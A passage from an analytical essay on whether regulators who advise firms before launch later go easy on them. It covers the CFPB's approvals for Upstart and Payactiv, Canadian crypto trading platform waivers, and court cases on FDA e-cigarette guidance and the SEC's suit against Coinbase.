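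The bureau had now given a legal opinion on a named product, which it never did for Upstart. Two consumer groups said that the approval shielded Payactiv from anyone's claims under the Act, even if the bureau's reasoning proved wrong. But the bureau wrote in 2025 that such approvals could never bind states or private plaintiffs.

The groups, the National Consumer Law Center and Center for Responsible Lending, made this point in an October 2021 letter, *Concern about prior leadership's finding*. They mainly complained that Payactiv was misusing the approval. They said the company had called it a "clear signal" that Payactiv set the "gold standard", and was citing it to persuade state legislatures to exempt products the bureau had not approved. A companion letter with 96 signatories, the National Consumer Law Center's *Rescind earned wage access advisory opinion and sandbox approval* (2021),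 accused Payactiv of claiming that its programme was "the only way to remain in compliance with the CFPB". If so, Payactiv was also using the approval against its competitors. Both letters asked the bureau to order the company to stop.

The groups were campaigning against the whole programme, so they had reason to pick the worst examples, but the bureau came to a similar view. On 3 June 2022 its enforcement office told Payactiv that it was considering whether to recommend ending the approval, because the company had wrongly suggested that the bureau endorsed it or its products. According to the bureau, Payactiv gave notice on 21 June that it planned to change its fees, which would have required a modified approval. Payactiv asked to end the approval instead so that it could make the change "quickly and flexibly". The bureau agreed on 30 June.

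Payactiv gave much the same reason as Upstart for asking to end its approval, but it also faced a possible decision that it had misled people. The time needed for a review is a less convincing explanation in Payactiv's case, because revised fees are easier to assess than dozens of new variables in an AI model. Whatever Payactiv's motive, the request let it avoid that decision and let the bureau end the approval without having to defend its reasons.

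The bureau therefore did police claims that implied its approval, using its enforcement staff. Its warning came almost eight months after the consumer groups complained, which was not especially quick, and it imposed no penalty. Losing a permission can count as enforcement only if the authority takes it away against the firm's wishes, and both firms had asked to end theirs.

### A change of director

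A change of leadership could instead explain why both protections ended. Kathy Kraninger, the bureau's director under President Trump, approved them in the last weeks of 2020 and left the following January. Rohit Chopra, President Biden's choice, became director on 12 October 2021, according to Perkins Coie's *Fintech Legal Report* (2021). The consumer groups sent their letters the same day.

The change clearly mattered to Upstart. Manas (2022) reported in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* that the company cited changing priorities at the bureau as well as the need to keep its models accurate. The published terms of the 2020 letter required Upstart to notify the bureau of significant changes but did not require it to wait for approval, so a friendlier bureau might have let the changes go ahead. Still, the promise covered only the model described in the application, and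 any director would eventually have had to ask whether a much-altered model was still the same one. Upstart had also announced its new variables six weeks before the bureau closed the innovation office.

In the Payactiv case, Chopra's staff objected to conduct that was inconsistent with the original approval, which came with a statement that it was not an endorsement. Kraninger left too soon after the approval for us to know whether she would have objected too.

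Chopra's bureau probably ended up in these disputes because it was more sceptical of the firms than Kraninger's had been. Reluctance to sanction is supposed to come from embarrassment, but Chopra had little to be embarrassed about. He could blame any mistake on his predecessor, and each failure supported his case against the programme. This limits what we can learn about advisers from the two cases, because neither required an official to admit his own misjudgement, which is much harder.

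Changes of leadership also altered the bureau's view of the law. In 2024 it proposed an interpretation that would have treated much of the early-wage business as credit. It withdrew the proposal in December 2025. In *A Win for Workers* (2025), Payactiv celebrated a new opinion that such services are not credit. Over five years, a firm's legal position at the bureau seems to have depended more on who was director than on whether the firm had received advice.

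### Three versions of the policy

The bureau's policy on advice swung in a similar way. It adopted its first policy on no-action letters in 2016, intending to use them sparingly, and Upstart's was the only one it issued in the first three years. In September 2019, under Kraninger, it made the letters easier to get and added the sandbox approvals that Payactiv would use.

On 24 May 2022 the bureau declared both programmes "ineffective". It said some participants had publicly claimed benefits that the bureau "expressly did not" give them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB States That It Did Not Scrap No-Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Programs* (2022). The programmes still took applications for a while. The bureau formally ended them on 30 September, saying they had failed to promote innovation that helped consumers and had not been transparent enough, according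 to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds No-Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Policies* (2022).

Chopra's bureau unexpectedly revived both schemes on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump returned to office. Many of the new conditions seem to respond to Upstart and Payactiv:

- Firms could not advertise an approval, because the bureau considered such marketing inherently deceptive.
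- The bureau would not approve only one firm on a topic, and would invite its competitors to apply.
- The public would have 60 days to comment on each application.
- An approval would lapse automatically if the firm materially changed the product without getting an amended approval.

The bureau would also generally refuse applications from firms whose outside lawyers had once been attorneys at the bureau. It feared that these lawyers would use old relationships to win special treatment, or would appear to. The law firm Husch Blackwell pointed out in *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) that the restriction lasted for life but did not apply to former officials whom the applicant employed directly. It also predicted that few firms would apply, partly because they would have to consent to regular examinations and reveal their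 plans to competitors.

When the bureau explained the conditions, it complained of "bait-and-switch" tactics by firms that negotiated an approval and then changed the product. This seems harsh, since by the bureau's own account in 2022 both firms gave notice of their plans, Upstart because its letter required it. The bureau also observed that Upstart had become a market leader after its first letter, although other companies had similar models, and that its shares began trading about two weeks after the second. Companies prepare share sales for months, so the second letter probably didn't prompt Upstart's, but it may have reassured investors.

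The bureau's next leadership withdrew both policies on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, before anyone found out whether the new conditions would work (Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*). The bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026, and the bureau does not seem to have replaced them by late 2026.

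### Whether anyone acted later

No public authority appears to have taken action against Upstart over its model, or against Payactiv over its early-wage service, since the protections ended. The bureau's own inaction is informative only for the two and a half years before Trump's return. In 2025 its new leaders fired scores of staff, abandoned some public cases and halted open investigations (Mogilnicki, Patterson and Stein, 2026, *Funding Haze And Deregulatory Pursuits*). They would probably have left both firms alone even if the bureau had never advised them.

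Before that, Chopra's bureau had reasons not to sue Upstart that were unrelated to any loyalty to the company. It had promised not to punish most past conduct, it had not done the legal analysis, and the monitor did not finish its work until March 2024. The bureau may also have investigated privately and found no violation.

State authorities had made no such promises, and they have acted against comparable firms. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over alleged failures to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). In August 2026 Colorado sued EarnIn, which offers early access to wages, over more than 3.1 million transactions (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Sues EarnIn Alleging Its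 Earned Wage Access Product Is Really a High-Cost Loan*, 2026). However, EarnIn deals directly with consumers, while Payactiv goes through employers.

DailyPay may be a better comparison for Payactiv, because it also recovers its money from users' paychecks but never received an approval from the bureau. New York's attorney general sued it in 2025. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Payday Loan App Litigation Tracker*, which covers only key cases, lists that case and many others but none against Payactiv. Critics of advice would expect this pattern, but New York had not advised Payactiv and so had no mistake of its own to hide. The two firms may also differ in their fees or in how many New Yorkers use them. If the old approval protected Payactiv at all, it probably did so by making other authorities think its product was safer, but there is no direct evidence of that.

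### A product that changes faster than its reviewer can work

Upstart's case raises the problem that a lender may change its model faster than a regulator can review it, even if the regulator is impartial and the lender is honest. If a lender makes a significant change every six weeks and a proper review takes ten, the lender produces eight new versions a year and the reviewer finishes five. The lender must either give up three improvements to wait for the reviews or go ahead, in which case the reviewer is soon studying a model that is no longer in use. Upstart asked to end its no-action letter 44 days after announcing the new variables, while the bureau was still asking for time to review them.

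Under the 2025 policy, protection lapsed whenever the product changed materially. This stops a firm from relying on advice about a model it has replaced, but it also gives the firm a reason to delay useful changes or leave the scheme. A firm that leaves no longer has to show the regulator its test results.

A regulator could instead agree with the firm on how the firm will test each new version, then check that it runs those tests. Upstart's 2020 letter partly took this approach, with regular tests for unequal effects. But agreeing on the test is difficult. Upstart and its independent monitor spent more than three years on the question and still reached an impasse over how to judge whether the model complied with the law.

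Frequent changes to the model also make the regulator's old test records less informative about the version that caused the harm, so the enforcement advantage it gained by advising the firm shrinks over time. The regulator should face less embarrassment, because it can truthfully say that it never examined the new version, and the firm will find it harder to argue that the regulator approved what went wrong. But customers who remember that a regulator once looked at "the model" are unlikely to know which version it examined.

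## Canada's crypto trading platforms

Every registered crypto trading platform in Canada has a special arrangement with its regulator, whereas Upstart and Payactiv were unusual among their competitors in having one. The crypto platforms are websites and apps where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. Canadian securities regulators brought them under supervision first through a sandbox and then through waivers for individual firms. The regulators also took action against platforms that stayed outside the scheme, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups.

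### Why platforms needed a waiver

Each Canadian province and territory has its own securities regulator. There is no national one, but the regulators coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA). Under provincial and territorial laws, anyone in the business of trading securities must register, and anyone who issues securities to the public must publish a prospectus (a formal disclosure document), unless an exemption applies.

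When a crypto platform stores coins for its customers, they have a contractual claim on the platform. Canadian regulators treat that claim as a security, even though bitcoin itself is not obviously one. An Ontario tribunal agreed in a 2024 case against the platform CoinField. It found that customers had put in money expecting a profit and depended on the platform's managers to get it, according to Cassels' *To Be or Not to Be a Security* (2024).

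A platform that simply opened for business was probably breaking the law, and it would have struggled to follow rules written for stockbrokers. The regulators could already waive or modify rules for individual firms, and they used this power to let platforms operate. They launched their sandbox in February 2017. At first it mostly admitted investment funds and firms selling new tokens, according to the CSA's *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions*. In August 2020, Wealthsimple became the first trading platform to come through it. Its waiver was temporary and allowed trading only in Bitcoin and Ether, according to the law firm Stikeman Elliott's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. becomes Canada's first registered crypto asset platform*.

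In March 2021 the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) told platforms to contact its staff about registering or face enforcement. From 2022 Canadian regulators expected platforms that were waiting for a decision to sign an undertaking, a set of promises similar to the conditions for registered platforms. Firms therefore needed the regulators' permission to stay in business, whereas a start-up might approach the FCA's sandbox for advice under less pressure.

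Unlike the FCA's no-action letters, which leave customers' claims intact, a waiver can also limit customers' legal remedies. The platform Newton tells customers in its *Crypto Asset Statement The Sandbox SAND* that it relies on a waiver of the prospectus requirement, and that they would not have the usual statutory rights to damages or to cancel a purchase if the statement misrepresented something.

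### What Sarro found

*Sandbox Fictions*, by Douglas Sarro, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examines how the regulators developed this approach. It covers the terms of the waivers, the regulators' public statements and their actions. Because it is a case study of one industry, it is better at revealing gaps between the written terms and the regulators' conduct than at showing what caused them.

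Sarro found that the regulators kept using individual waivers long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. When he wrote, 19 platforms were operating under these waivers. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation.

Some differences may be justified. A platform that passes orders to another firm presents different risks from one that runs its own market, and a waiver from 2021 may differ from one from 2024 only because it is older. But outsiders who don't know the reasons cannot tell a sensible adjustment from a favour. If the regulators let one platform do something they forbid another to do, the second cannot easily show that the treatment was unfair.

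Sarro also found that the regulators rarely anticipated new dangers, which a sandbox is supposed to help them do. They tended to act on a risk if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities markets. Otherwise they waited until customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction.

The timing of the rules partly supports this. Several platforms became insolvent in 2022, including FTX, one of the world's largest. In February 2023 the CSA demanded stricter undertakings and said they were a response to the insolvencies, according to FXStreet's *New Canadian rules for crypto trading platforms leave little room for stablecoins* (2023). The earlier collapse of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform, is less clear evidence. The regulators published their first proposals for platforms in March 2019, soon after it failed, but proposals like these take months to prepare,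 so the regulators had probably started work on them before the collapse.

This pattern fits the prediction that an adviser acts slowly while few people know about a problem and quickly once everyone does. However, regulators who have never advised anyone also tend to tighten rules after a disaster. Sarro's finding does show that close contact with firms did not end this tendency.

### The stablecoin example

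A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to keep the same value as an ordinary currency, such as the US dollar. The undertakings of February 2023 barred platforms from offering stablecoins without the regulators' consent (Brownell, 2023, *CSA ramps up crypto crackdown with new deadline for unregistered trading platforms*). In October the CSA clarified an interim approach that called for promises from the companies issuing the coins, and gave the industry until 30 April 2024 to comply.

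The deadline passed without the issuers' undertakings. In September 2025 the OSC's *Crypto Businesses* listed only one issuer that had given one, the American company Circle, which did so in December 2024. Sarro reports that the regulators tolerated stablecoin trading on the platforms throughout 2023 and 2024, although their public statements suggested that it violated the waivers.

This could be because the regulators were reluctant to impose sanctions. They had admitted these platforms and told the public to use them, so bringing a case against several at once would have been awkward.

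It could also have been a sensible transition. A sudden ban would have forced customers to sell their stablecoins or move them elsewhere, possibly to a platform with fewer safeguards. The CSA had not forgotten the problem. It published updates to its approach in April and September 2024, and eventually got Circle's undertaking. But if the regulators wanted to allow the trading in the meantime, they could have written temporary permission into the waivers, which they amended fairly often.

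A lack of capacity is harder to assess. The OSC announced action against offshore platforms in September and October 2023, so it could still bring cases. But checking whether a stablecoin issuer has enough money to repay its customers takes different skills from proving that an unregistered platform has customers in Ontario.

The regulators may also have doubted their legal position. The trade group Web3 Canada argued in its *Industry Response CSA Staff Notice 21 333* (2024) that stablecoins are for payments and are not securities, and it asked the CSA to drop or postpone the April deadline. Such doubt is a weaker excuse for not acting against a platform that had promised not to offer stablecoins without consent, since offering them anyway would break that promise whether or not they are securities.

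Internal records could help separate these explanations. If the regulators were managing a transition, there should be a plan that gave every platform the same extra time and specified the consequences of missing the final date. If they lacked capacity, their other work should have been late too, including work they were keen to finish, and delays should have shortened when they hired more staff. Evidence of reluctance would be emails in which officials worried about how a case would reflect on the waivers they had granted, or a decision to punish an outsider for selling a stablecoin that they let insiders sell.

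That last comparison is difficult to make. An unregistered platform is already breaking the law by operating, so a regulator has little need to add a complaint about stablecoins. On the public record, a badly explained transition seems the most likely of the three, mainly because the CSA kept announcing what it wanted and when. The record does not rule out that officials were also glad to avoid a fight with firms they had allowed to operate.

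### Protecting customers' assets

The strongest point in the regulators' favour is that they reduced the most serious risk to customers, that a platform's managers would steal or lose their money and coins. The collapses of QuadrigaCX and FTX showed this danger. Sarro, who criticises much else, credits the regulators with reducing it.

Registered platforms must have controls to protect customers' assets and hand over cash or coins when a customer asks, according to the CSA's *Crypto Platforms*. The 2023 undertakings also dealt with keeping customers' assets separate from the platform's own, and with leverage, which lets customers trade with borrowed money. It is harder for managers to spend customers' coins if they must keep them separate and a regulator may check.

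It is hard to say how much the conditions reduced the risk. Large thefts are rare, so 19 platforms could go several years without one by luck. The platforms that accepted the conditions may also have been more honest to begin with.

### Platforms that stayed outside

Platforms had good reason to take the regulators' threats seriously. After the warning of March 2021, the OSC announced action against four international platforms, including Bybit, between May and August. In 2022 regulators banned KuCoin and Poloniex, according to *Registered Crypto Asset Trading Platforms*, a list by FCNB, New Brunswick's financial regulator. Markets Media reported that, from 2023, the CSA expected platforms to remove their Canadian customers and block new ones if they would not sign the stricter undertaking.

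CoinField, the platform in the 2024 tribunal case, never registered. It operated from 2018 to 2023, and 21 Ontario investors could not get their money out. The tribunal found that it had failed to keep their assets safe, refused withdrawals and made false statements to reassure them. The decision came after the platform had stopped operating, so enforcement could also be late against platforms that never registered.

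The regulators also stopped some platforms that were already in discussions with them. CatalX signed an undertaking in March 2023, and Alberta's regulator later ordered it to cease trading. VirgoCX had held a waiver since 2022, but its latest waiver, in January 2025, required it to wind down the business that needed registration. Satstreet's undertaking expired in May 2025 without the OSC registering it, and the company asked for a hearing. The public list does not show whether VirgoCX wanted to close, but the Alberta order was clearly enforcement, and it shows that a platform could lose its permission after years of discussions with regulators.

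Coinsquare is a less useful example because its misconduct came before its waiver. It settled a case with the OSC in July 2020 and received a waiver in October 2022. After the American broker Robinhood bought the company, Ontario's tribunal, with the OSC's agreement, relaxed two of the settlement's conditions in November 2026. Coinsquare no longer needs a majority of independent directors, and it can use Robinhood's whistleblower programme instead of its own. The tribunal's *Decision in brief* (2026) explains that the people whose actions led to the conditions had left about six years earlier. The change seems reasonable and does not suggest a special favour to a firm in the scheme.

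Outsiders faced bans and tribunal cases, while insiders mostly faced conditions and reviews. The regulators pursued outsiders mainly for refusing to register, which insiders by definition had not done, so the difference is not evidence of favouritism. The scheme also relied on the threat to outsiders, because platforms would have had little reason to accept costly conditions if they could safely ignore the regulators. CatalX and CoinField are the closest the lists come to an insider and an outsider with a similar breach, but the lists do not explain the order against CatalX.

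Customers may be in a better position to sue an outsider. In a class action against Binance, the largest global exchange, customers claim that it sold them securities without a prospectus. Ontario courts found a basis for letting them cancel their purchases, according to Mondaq's *Ontario Court of Appeal affirms application of securities laws*, but have not decided whether they should win. Customers could not make the same claim against a platform whose waiver excuses it from publishing a prospectus.

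### Six years of temporary permission

The regulators have not replaced the waivers with general rules. The law firm Stikeman Elliott wrote in Global Legal Insights' *Blockchain & Cryptocurrency Regulation 2026* that Canada had no specific rules for digital assets, only guidance from regulators' staff. New Brunswick lists 12 registered platforms with individual waivers, the newest from June 2026.

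Wealthsimple's August 2020 permission was meant to be temporary, but it has led to at least five further decisions, the latest in November 2026. Newton received its first waiver in August 2022 and new ones in March of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Coinbase, which fought the SEC in court over whether it had to register in the United States, got a Canadian waiver in April 2024 and a second one two years later.

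The regulators are moving platforms towards a more standard arrangement. Since August 2024 they have sent new applicants to the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), the industry body that supervises investment dealers. CIRO's *Proposed Crypto Trading Platform Regulation Fee Model* (2026) assumes that most platforms will have registered by April 2028. CIRO members share a common rulebook, but membership does not end the need for a waiver. Six of the 12 platforms on New Brunswick's list were already registered as investment dealers, and all six still had one.

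The CSA has shown that general rules are possible by writing some for investment funds that hold cryptocurrencies. In 2025, its *Amendments to National Instrument 81-102 Investment Funds Pertaining to Crypto Assets* turned waivers it had routinely granted to these funds into ordinary rules. Trading platforms are more varied than funds and hold customers' assets directly, which may explain some of the six-year delay, but probably not all of it.

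Repeated short waivers help enforcement because the platform has to ask for a new one each time, and the regulator can refuse or add a condition without first proving a breach at a tribunal. But each renewal also makes the regulator more responsible for the platform, and refusing becomes harder as the platform gains customers. This power to refuse or add conditions may therefore be strongest in the first year or two, when the regulator knows least about how the business will turn out.

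Individual decisions also still give some firms an advantage. In November 2026 the regulators let Wealthsimple offer stablecoins that have not filed paperwork with them, if a Canadian financial institution issues the coins. Their decision gave the example of CADD, a Canadian-dollar coin that Wealthsimple backs. Wealthsimple's chief legal officer said that businesses could now use CADD for payments without worrying about breaking registration rules (Brownell, 2026, *Securities regulators just gave a Wealthsimple-backed stablecoin a major leg up*). A CSA spokesperson confirmed that financial institutions could issue stablecoins without registering as dealers, but would not comment on what this meant for the use of CADD in payments. If CADD later ran into trouble, merchants might well say they had thought the regulators approved it.

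General rules for stablecoins may come from the federal government instead. In October 2026 it published draft regulations under a new Stablecoin Act. The Canada Gazette's *Stablecoin Regulations* (2026) noted that, for now, provincial regulators oversee stablecoins through the trading platforms. Federal rules would put the issuers under an authority that has not spent years negotiating with the platforms.

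In November 2026 the provincial regulators started again with a new kind of product. Through the CSA, they invited firms to propose tokenized products, such as shares or bonds recorded as digital tokens, so that they could work out with the firms how existing rules apply. *CSA launches Phase 2 of Project Tokenization, invites proposals from market participants* (2026) mentions further guidance, policy development and testing as possible results. Sarro suggests that anyone designing such a scheme should decide when regulators must replace individual waivers with general rules. The best time to set that deadline is before any firm has customers who depend on its waiver.

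## Two court cases in which firms said earlier contact amounted to approval

A Canadian crypto platform can show a court the waiver its regulator signed. Many firms have something weaker, such as published guidance, a few meetings or a review of their paperwork, and some have argued that this should protect them too. If courts often agreed, a regulator that had advised a firm might be unable to punish it later. An e-cigarette maker and a crypto exchange have recently made versions of this argument in American courts, with little success.

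### When an official's word binds the government

Estoppel prevents people from going back on a statement that someone else has reasonably relied on. American courts rarely apply it against the federal government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, followed the out-of-date answer he received and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because officials cannot pay money that Congress has not authorised. It also said that it had reversed every finding of estoppel it had reviewed.

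If an official's mistaken advice could bind the government, a firm that received it would be exempt from a rule meant to protect everyone else. Refusing to bind the government is still hard on people who asked an honest question, and the Supreme Court has not entirely ruled out estoppel, which would hold the government to such advice. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a home-care provider had asked the insurer that handled its Medicare claims whether it could bill for certain wages, and the insurer wrongly said yes. The Court let the government recover the money, partly because the provider had relied on an oral answer from someone with no power to decide the question. The Court observed that officials think more carefully about advice they have to write down.

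Defendants do somewhat better in criminal cases. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), a company accused of dumping waste in a river said that the army engineers' regulations had led it to think the law covered only waste that blocked ships. The Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to present that defence at trial.

Firms facing a civil penalty more often turn to fair notice, which bars an agency from punishing conduct that a reasonable firm could not have known was forbidden. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the environmental agency's reading of its rules on toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the rules were too unclear for General Electric to have worked out that reading. Past advice can help a firm by showing how a sensible reader would have understood the rule, but it helps the agency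 if it was a warning.

A firm can also challenge an agency for changing its position without explanation. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) and *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to change policy if they acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider people who relied heavily on the old policy. A firm that wins on this ground usually gets only a new decision, and the agency may refuse the firm again with a better explanation.

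English courts ask whether an official created a "legitimate expectation". In the leading case, *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990), investors who had asked tax officials how they would treat certain bonds tried to hold the Revenue to the answers and lost. Lord Justice Bingham said that taxpayers can do this only if they disclosed all the relevant facts and the answer was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

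A second tax case, *Matrix-Securities* (1994), is closer to pre-launch advice. Before selling a tax-saving investment to the public, the promoter got written clearance from a local inspector, which the Revenue then withdrew. The House of Lords sided with the Revenue because the promoter's letter requesting clearance had not fairly disclosed how the scheme worked.

English law is more generous than American law to people who pass these tests. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal made a health authority keep its promise to give severely disabled patients a home for life. But a firm with only an informal steer from the FCA would probably fail the tests, because the steer comes with a warning that the FCA may change its mind. A case officer's carefully chosen questions would count for even less. A firm with written individual guidance might pass, and the FCA's rulebook already protects firms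 that follow such guidance.

Regulators can avoid these uncertainties by making an express promise, as the CFPB did in its no-action letters, and legislators can write protection into law, as the EU has done against fines in its AI sandboxes. Cases are hard when a firm believes it received a promise that the regulator never made.

### What the FDA told e-cigarette makers

Under a 2009 law, a company needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that the product is appropriate for protecting public health. For a flavoured e-cigarette, the FDA weighs the benefit to smokers who might switch to something less harmful against the risk to teenagers who might take up nicotine. The FDA brought e-cigarettes under the law in 2016 and spent several years explaining, in guidance documents and public meetings,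 what applicants should send.

Wages and White Lion Investments, trading as Triton Distribution, applied to sell e-cigarette liquids in flavours such as pink lemonade and crème brûlée. The FDA turned the company down in September 2021 because it lacked "robust and reliable evidence" that the flavours helped adults to stop smoking, according to Gaffney's *E-cigarette lawsuit may imperil FDA's regulation of medical products* (2024). The agency also refused a very large number of other flavoured products around the same time.

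Triton and other makers sued. Ralph Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, describes four complaints:

- The FDA had said that long and expensive studies were unnecessary, then faulted the companies for not having done them.
- It had let companies choose which products to compare theirs with, then faulted them for not choosing tobacco-flavoured ones.
- It had treated some types of device as a higher priority for enforcement, then refused sweet and fruity flavours for every type.
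- It had called for plans showing how companies would keep their marketing away from teenagers, then never considered the plans.

Three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, first ruled for the FDA. In January 2024 the full court reversed them and accused the FDA of a "surprise switcheroo" that had sent companies on a "wild goose chase". It held that the FDA had denied the companies fair notice, changed its position without admitting it and penalised them for relying on its instructions in good faith. The court did not think the many disclaimers in the guidance excused the FDA. By its reasoning, a company could rely on any reasonable reading of the guidance, even if the FDA had meant something else.

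Other federal appeals courts had rejected similar challenges. Advocates told the Supreme Court that many companies then took their cases to the Fifth Circuit, according to Robinson's *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub* (2025).

The FDA warned the Supreme Court that agencies would give less guidance if courts settled every ambiguity against them. The warning was self-serving but plausible. Gaffney expected that regulators might fall back on "cryptic verbal advice", which resembles the "code" that firms in the FCA's sandbox complained about. The companies could reply that advice is of little use if the adviser can disown it after they have followed it for years.

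### The Supreme Court's reversal

On 2 April 2025 all nine justices sided with the FDA. Justice Alito's opinion treated the dispute as one about change of position, so the Court first asked whether the FDA had changed its position. It found that the FDA had not done so on studies, comparisons or device types. The FDA had never clearly promised to accept weaker evidence. Its documents showed that it was "feeling its way towards a final stance", in the opinion's words as quoted by Hall, and was unable or unwilling to say precisely what applicants would have to provide. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the Fifth Circuit had been too eager to find firm commitments in guidance full of caveats.

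Under this reasoning, a regulator that gives vague advice keeps more freedom than one that gives precise advice. If the FDA had published a list of sufficient studies and then refused a company that had done them all, the company would have had a much better case. Because the FDA hedged, it could demand more later. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but did not accept that the FDA had still been working out what to require. In her view, it had deliberately given applicants some flexibility in how they met the requirements.

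Alito also wrote for the justices that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest", a line that Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights. This matters for advised firms in general, because a firm that assumes its friendly regulator will be lenient gets no legal help from that assumption if the regulator decides to enforce strictly.

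The FDA had, however, called the marketing plans critical and then not looked at them. Before the Supreme Court, it argued only that this error was harmless because it would have refused the companies anyway. The justices thought both sides had overstated their case on when an error is harmless, and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit. The FDA has a fairly good argument, because it had refused other makers after reading similar plans, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025). Even if the companies win on this point, they will probably get another review of their applications rather than permission to sell.

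The Court also did not decide whether the FDA should have made formal rules instead of issuing guidance. Hall notes that the Court did not explain how a change in guidance differs from a change in a regulation.

The case is an imperfect guide to pre-launch advice, because the FDA was mostly addressing a whole industry. A letter to one company about one product would make it harder for the agency to argue that its views had been tentative. The law also put the burden of proof on the applicants, whereas a regulator that wants to fine a firm normally has to prove the breach. Ambiguous advice may therefore help a firm facing a fine more than it helped these applicants.

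The FDA had coached these companies for years but showed no sign of reluctance to reject their applications. It refused nearly all their flavoured products, which led to a long court fight over its own guidance. However, it had worked with so many applicants that its staff had little reason to feel responsible for any particular one.

### Coinbase's share listing

Coinbase had more individual contact with the SEC. Before its shares began trading in April 2021, the crypto exchange had to file a registration statement describing its business, and SEC staff reviewed the statement. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. Its business was much the same as the one described in the statement.

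Coinbase argued that the SEC had undermined its own case by declaring the company's registration statement effective, according to Akin Gump's *Coinbase Court Embraces 'Ecosystem' Approach to Identifying Crypto-Asset Securities*. The SEC's lawyers replied that Coinbase was treating the review of that statement as confirmation that its business was legal "at that time and for all time", as The Block's *Coinbase knew it violated securities law, SEC says* (2023) reported.

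The US Securities Act already addresses a version of this claim. It provides that an effective registration statement does not mean the SEC has approved the security, and it forbids anyone to tell buyers that it does. The provision covers the shares, not the business, but similar reasoning applies to the business. Staff who review a listing check whether investors are getting the information they need, which can include a warning that the business might be illegal. Coinbase warned in its own filing that regulators might treat some of the assets on its platform as securities.

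Still, most people would find it odd for an agency to read a detailed account of a business, let the public buy shares in it and call it unlawful two years later. At a hearing in July 2023, the SEC's counsel said that allowing a listing was not "blessing the underlying business". The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, suggested that the SEC could have warned Coinbase first, according to International Business Times' *Judge Schools SEC, Says Agency Could've Given Exchange Heads Up*.

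Failla (2024), the March ruling in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc*, mentioned the SEC's review of Coinbase's listing only as background and did not settle whether it implied approval. Judge Failla ruled instead on whether Coinbase had fair notice that securities law could apply to its conduct. Coinbase relied heavily on testimony from May 2021, in which the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had suggested that only Congress could fill a gap in the agency's power over crypto exchanges. Failla also considered what the SEC had published earlier. In a 2017 report, it had warned that trading platforms using blockchain technology might have to register, and in 2019 it had published a framework for deciding when a crypto asset is sold as a security.

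Coinbase's own conduct hurt its case more. In 2016 it published a guide to the legal test for securities. In 2018 it was asking the makers of new tokens for information relevant to that test, and in 2019 it helped found a group that scored tokens against it. Failla wrote that Coinbase might have reached a different conclusion from the SEC's but "can hardly claim" it didn't know the SEC could sue.

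Coinbase also said it had approached the SEC several times to discuss how securities law applied to its business. In a footnote, Failla called this "commendable" but held that it "does not foreclose the SEC from bringing this enforcement action". This sentence is the closest the ruling comes to addressing whether seeking advice protects a firm.

The ruling came early in the case, when Failla had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true. She let most of the claims proceed and dismissed one about Coinbase's digital wallet. A full trial might have produced better evidence about what SEC staff said to the company before the listing.

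Even a court open to the idea of implied approval would have had to ask what the SEC had reviewed. Coinbase offered about 55 crypto assets when it listed its shares and about 254 by March 2023. It added Solana's SOL, one of the tokens Failla examined in detail, around June 2021, two months after the shares began trading, so the SEC could hardly have approved that decision during its review. Coinbase's argument looks stronger for its staking programme, which pays customers for committing their tokens to help run a blockchain. The programme began in 2019, so it existed during the review, but Failla also let the SEC's claim about it proceed.

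### Why the SEC dropped the case

No higher court reviewed Failla's ruling. On 7 January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to appeal before trial, according to Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*. President Trump took office on 20 January, and the SEC set up a Crypto Task Force the next day. A month later Coinbase announced that SEC staff had agreed in principle to drop the case, which Weiss and Schwartz (2025) counted among a series of wins for the industry under Trump. The SEC (2025) confirmed the dismissal on 27 February, citing the task force's work on clearer rules for crypto.

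The SEC did not give the 2021 review as a reason, so the dismissal is poor evidence that earlier contact weakened enforcement. The outcome, like the CFPB's treatment of Upstart and Payactiv, seems to have depended mostly on who was running the agency.

The SEC's decision to sue is more informative, because the agency had reviewed Coinbase's listing only two years earlier. But the suit was less likely to embarrass the agency than it might have been, because one division reviews registration statements and another brings cases. Gensler also became chair a few days after Coinbase's shares began trading, so he did not have to defend the listing as his own decision.

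### Zero-sugar yogurt and other people's laws

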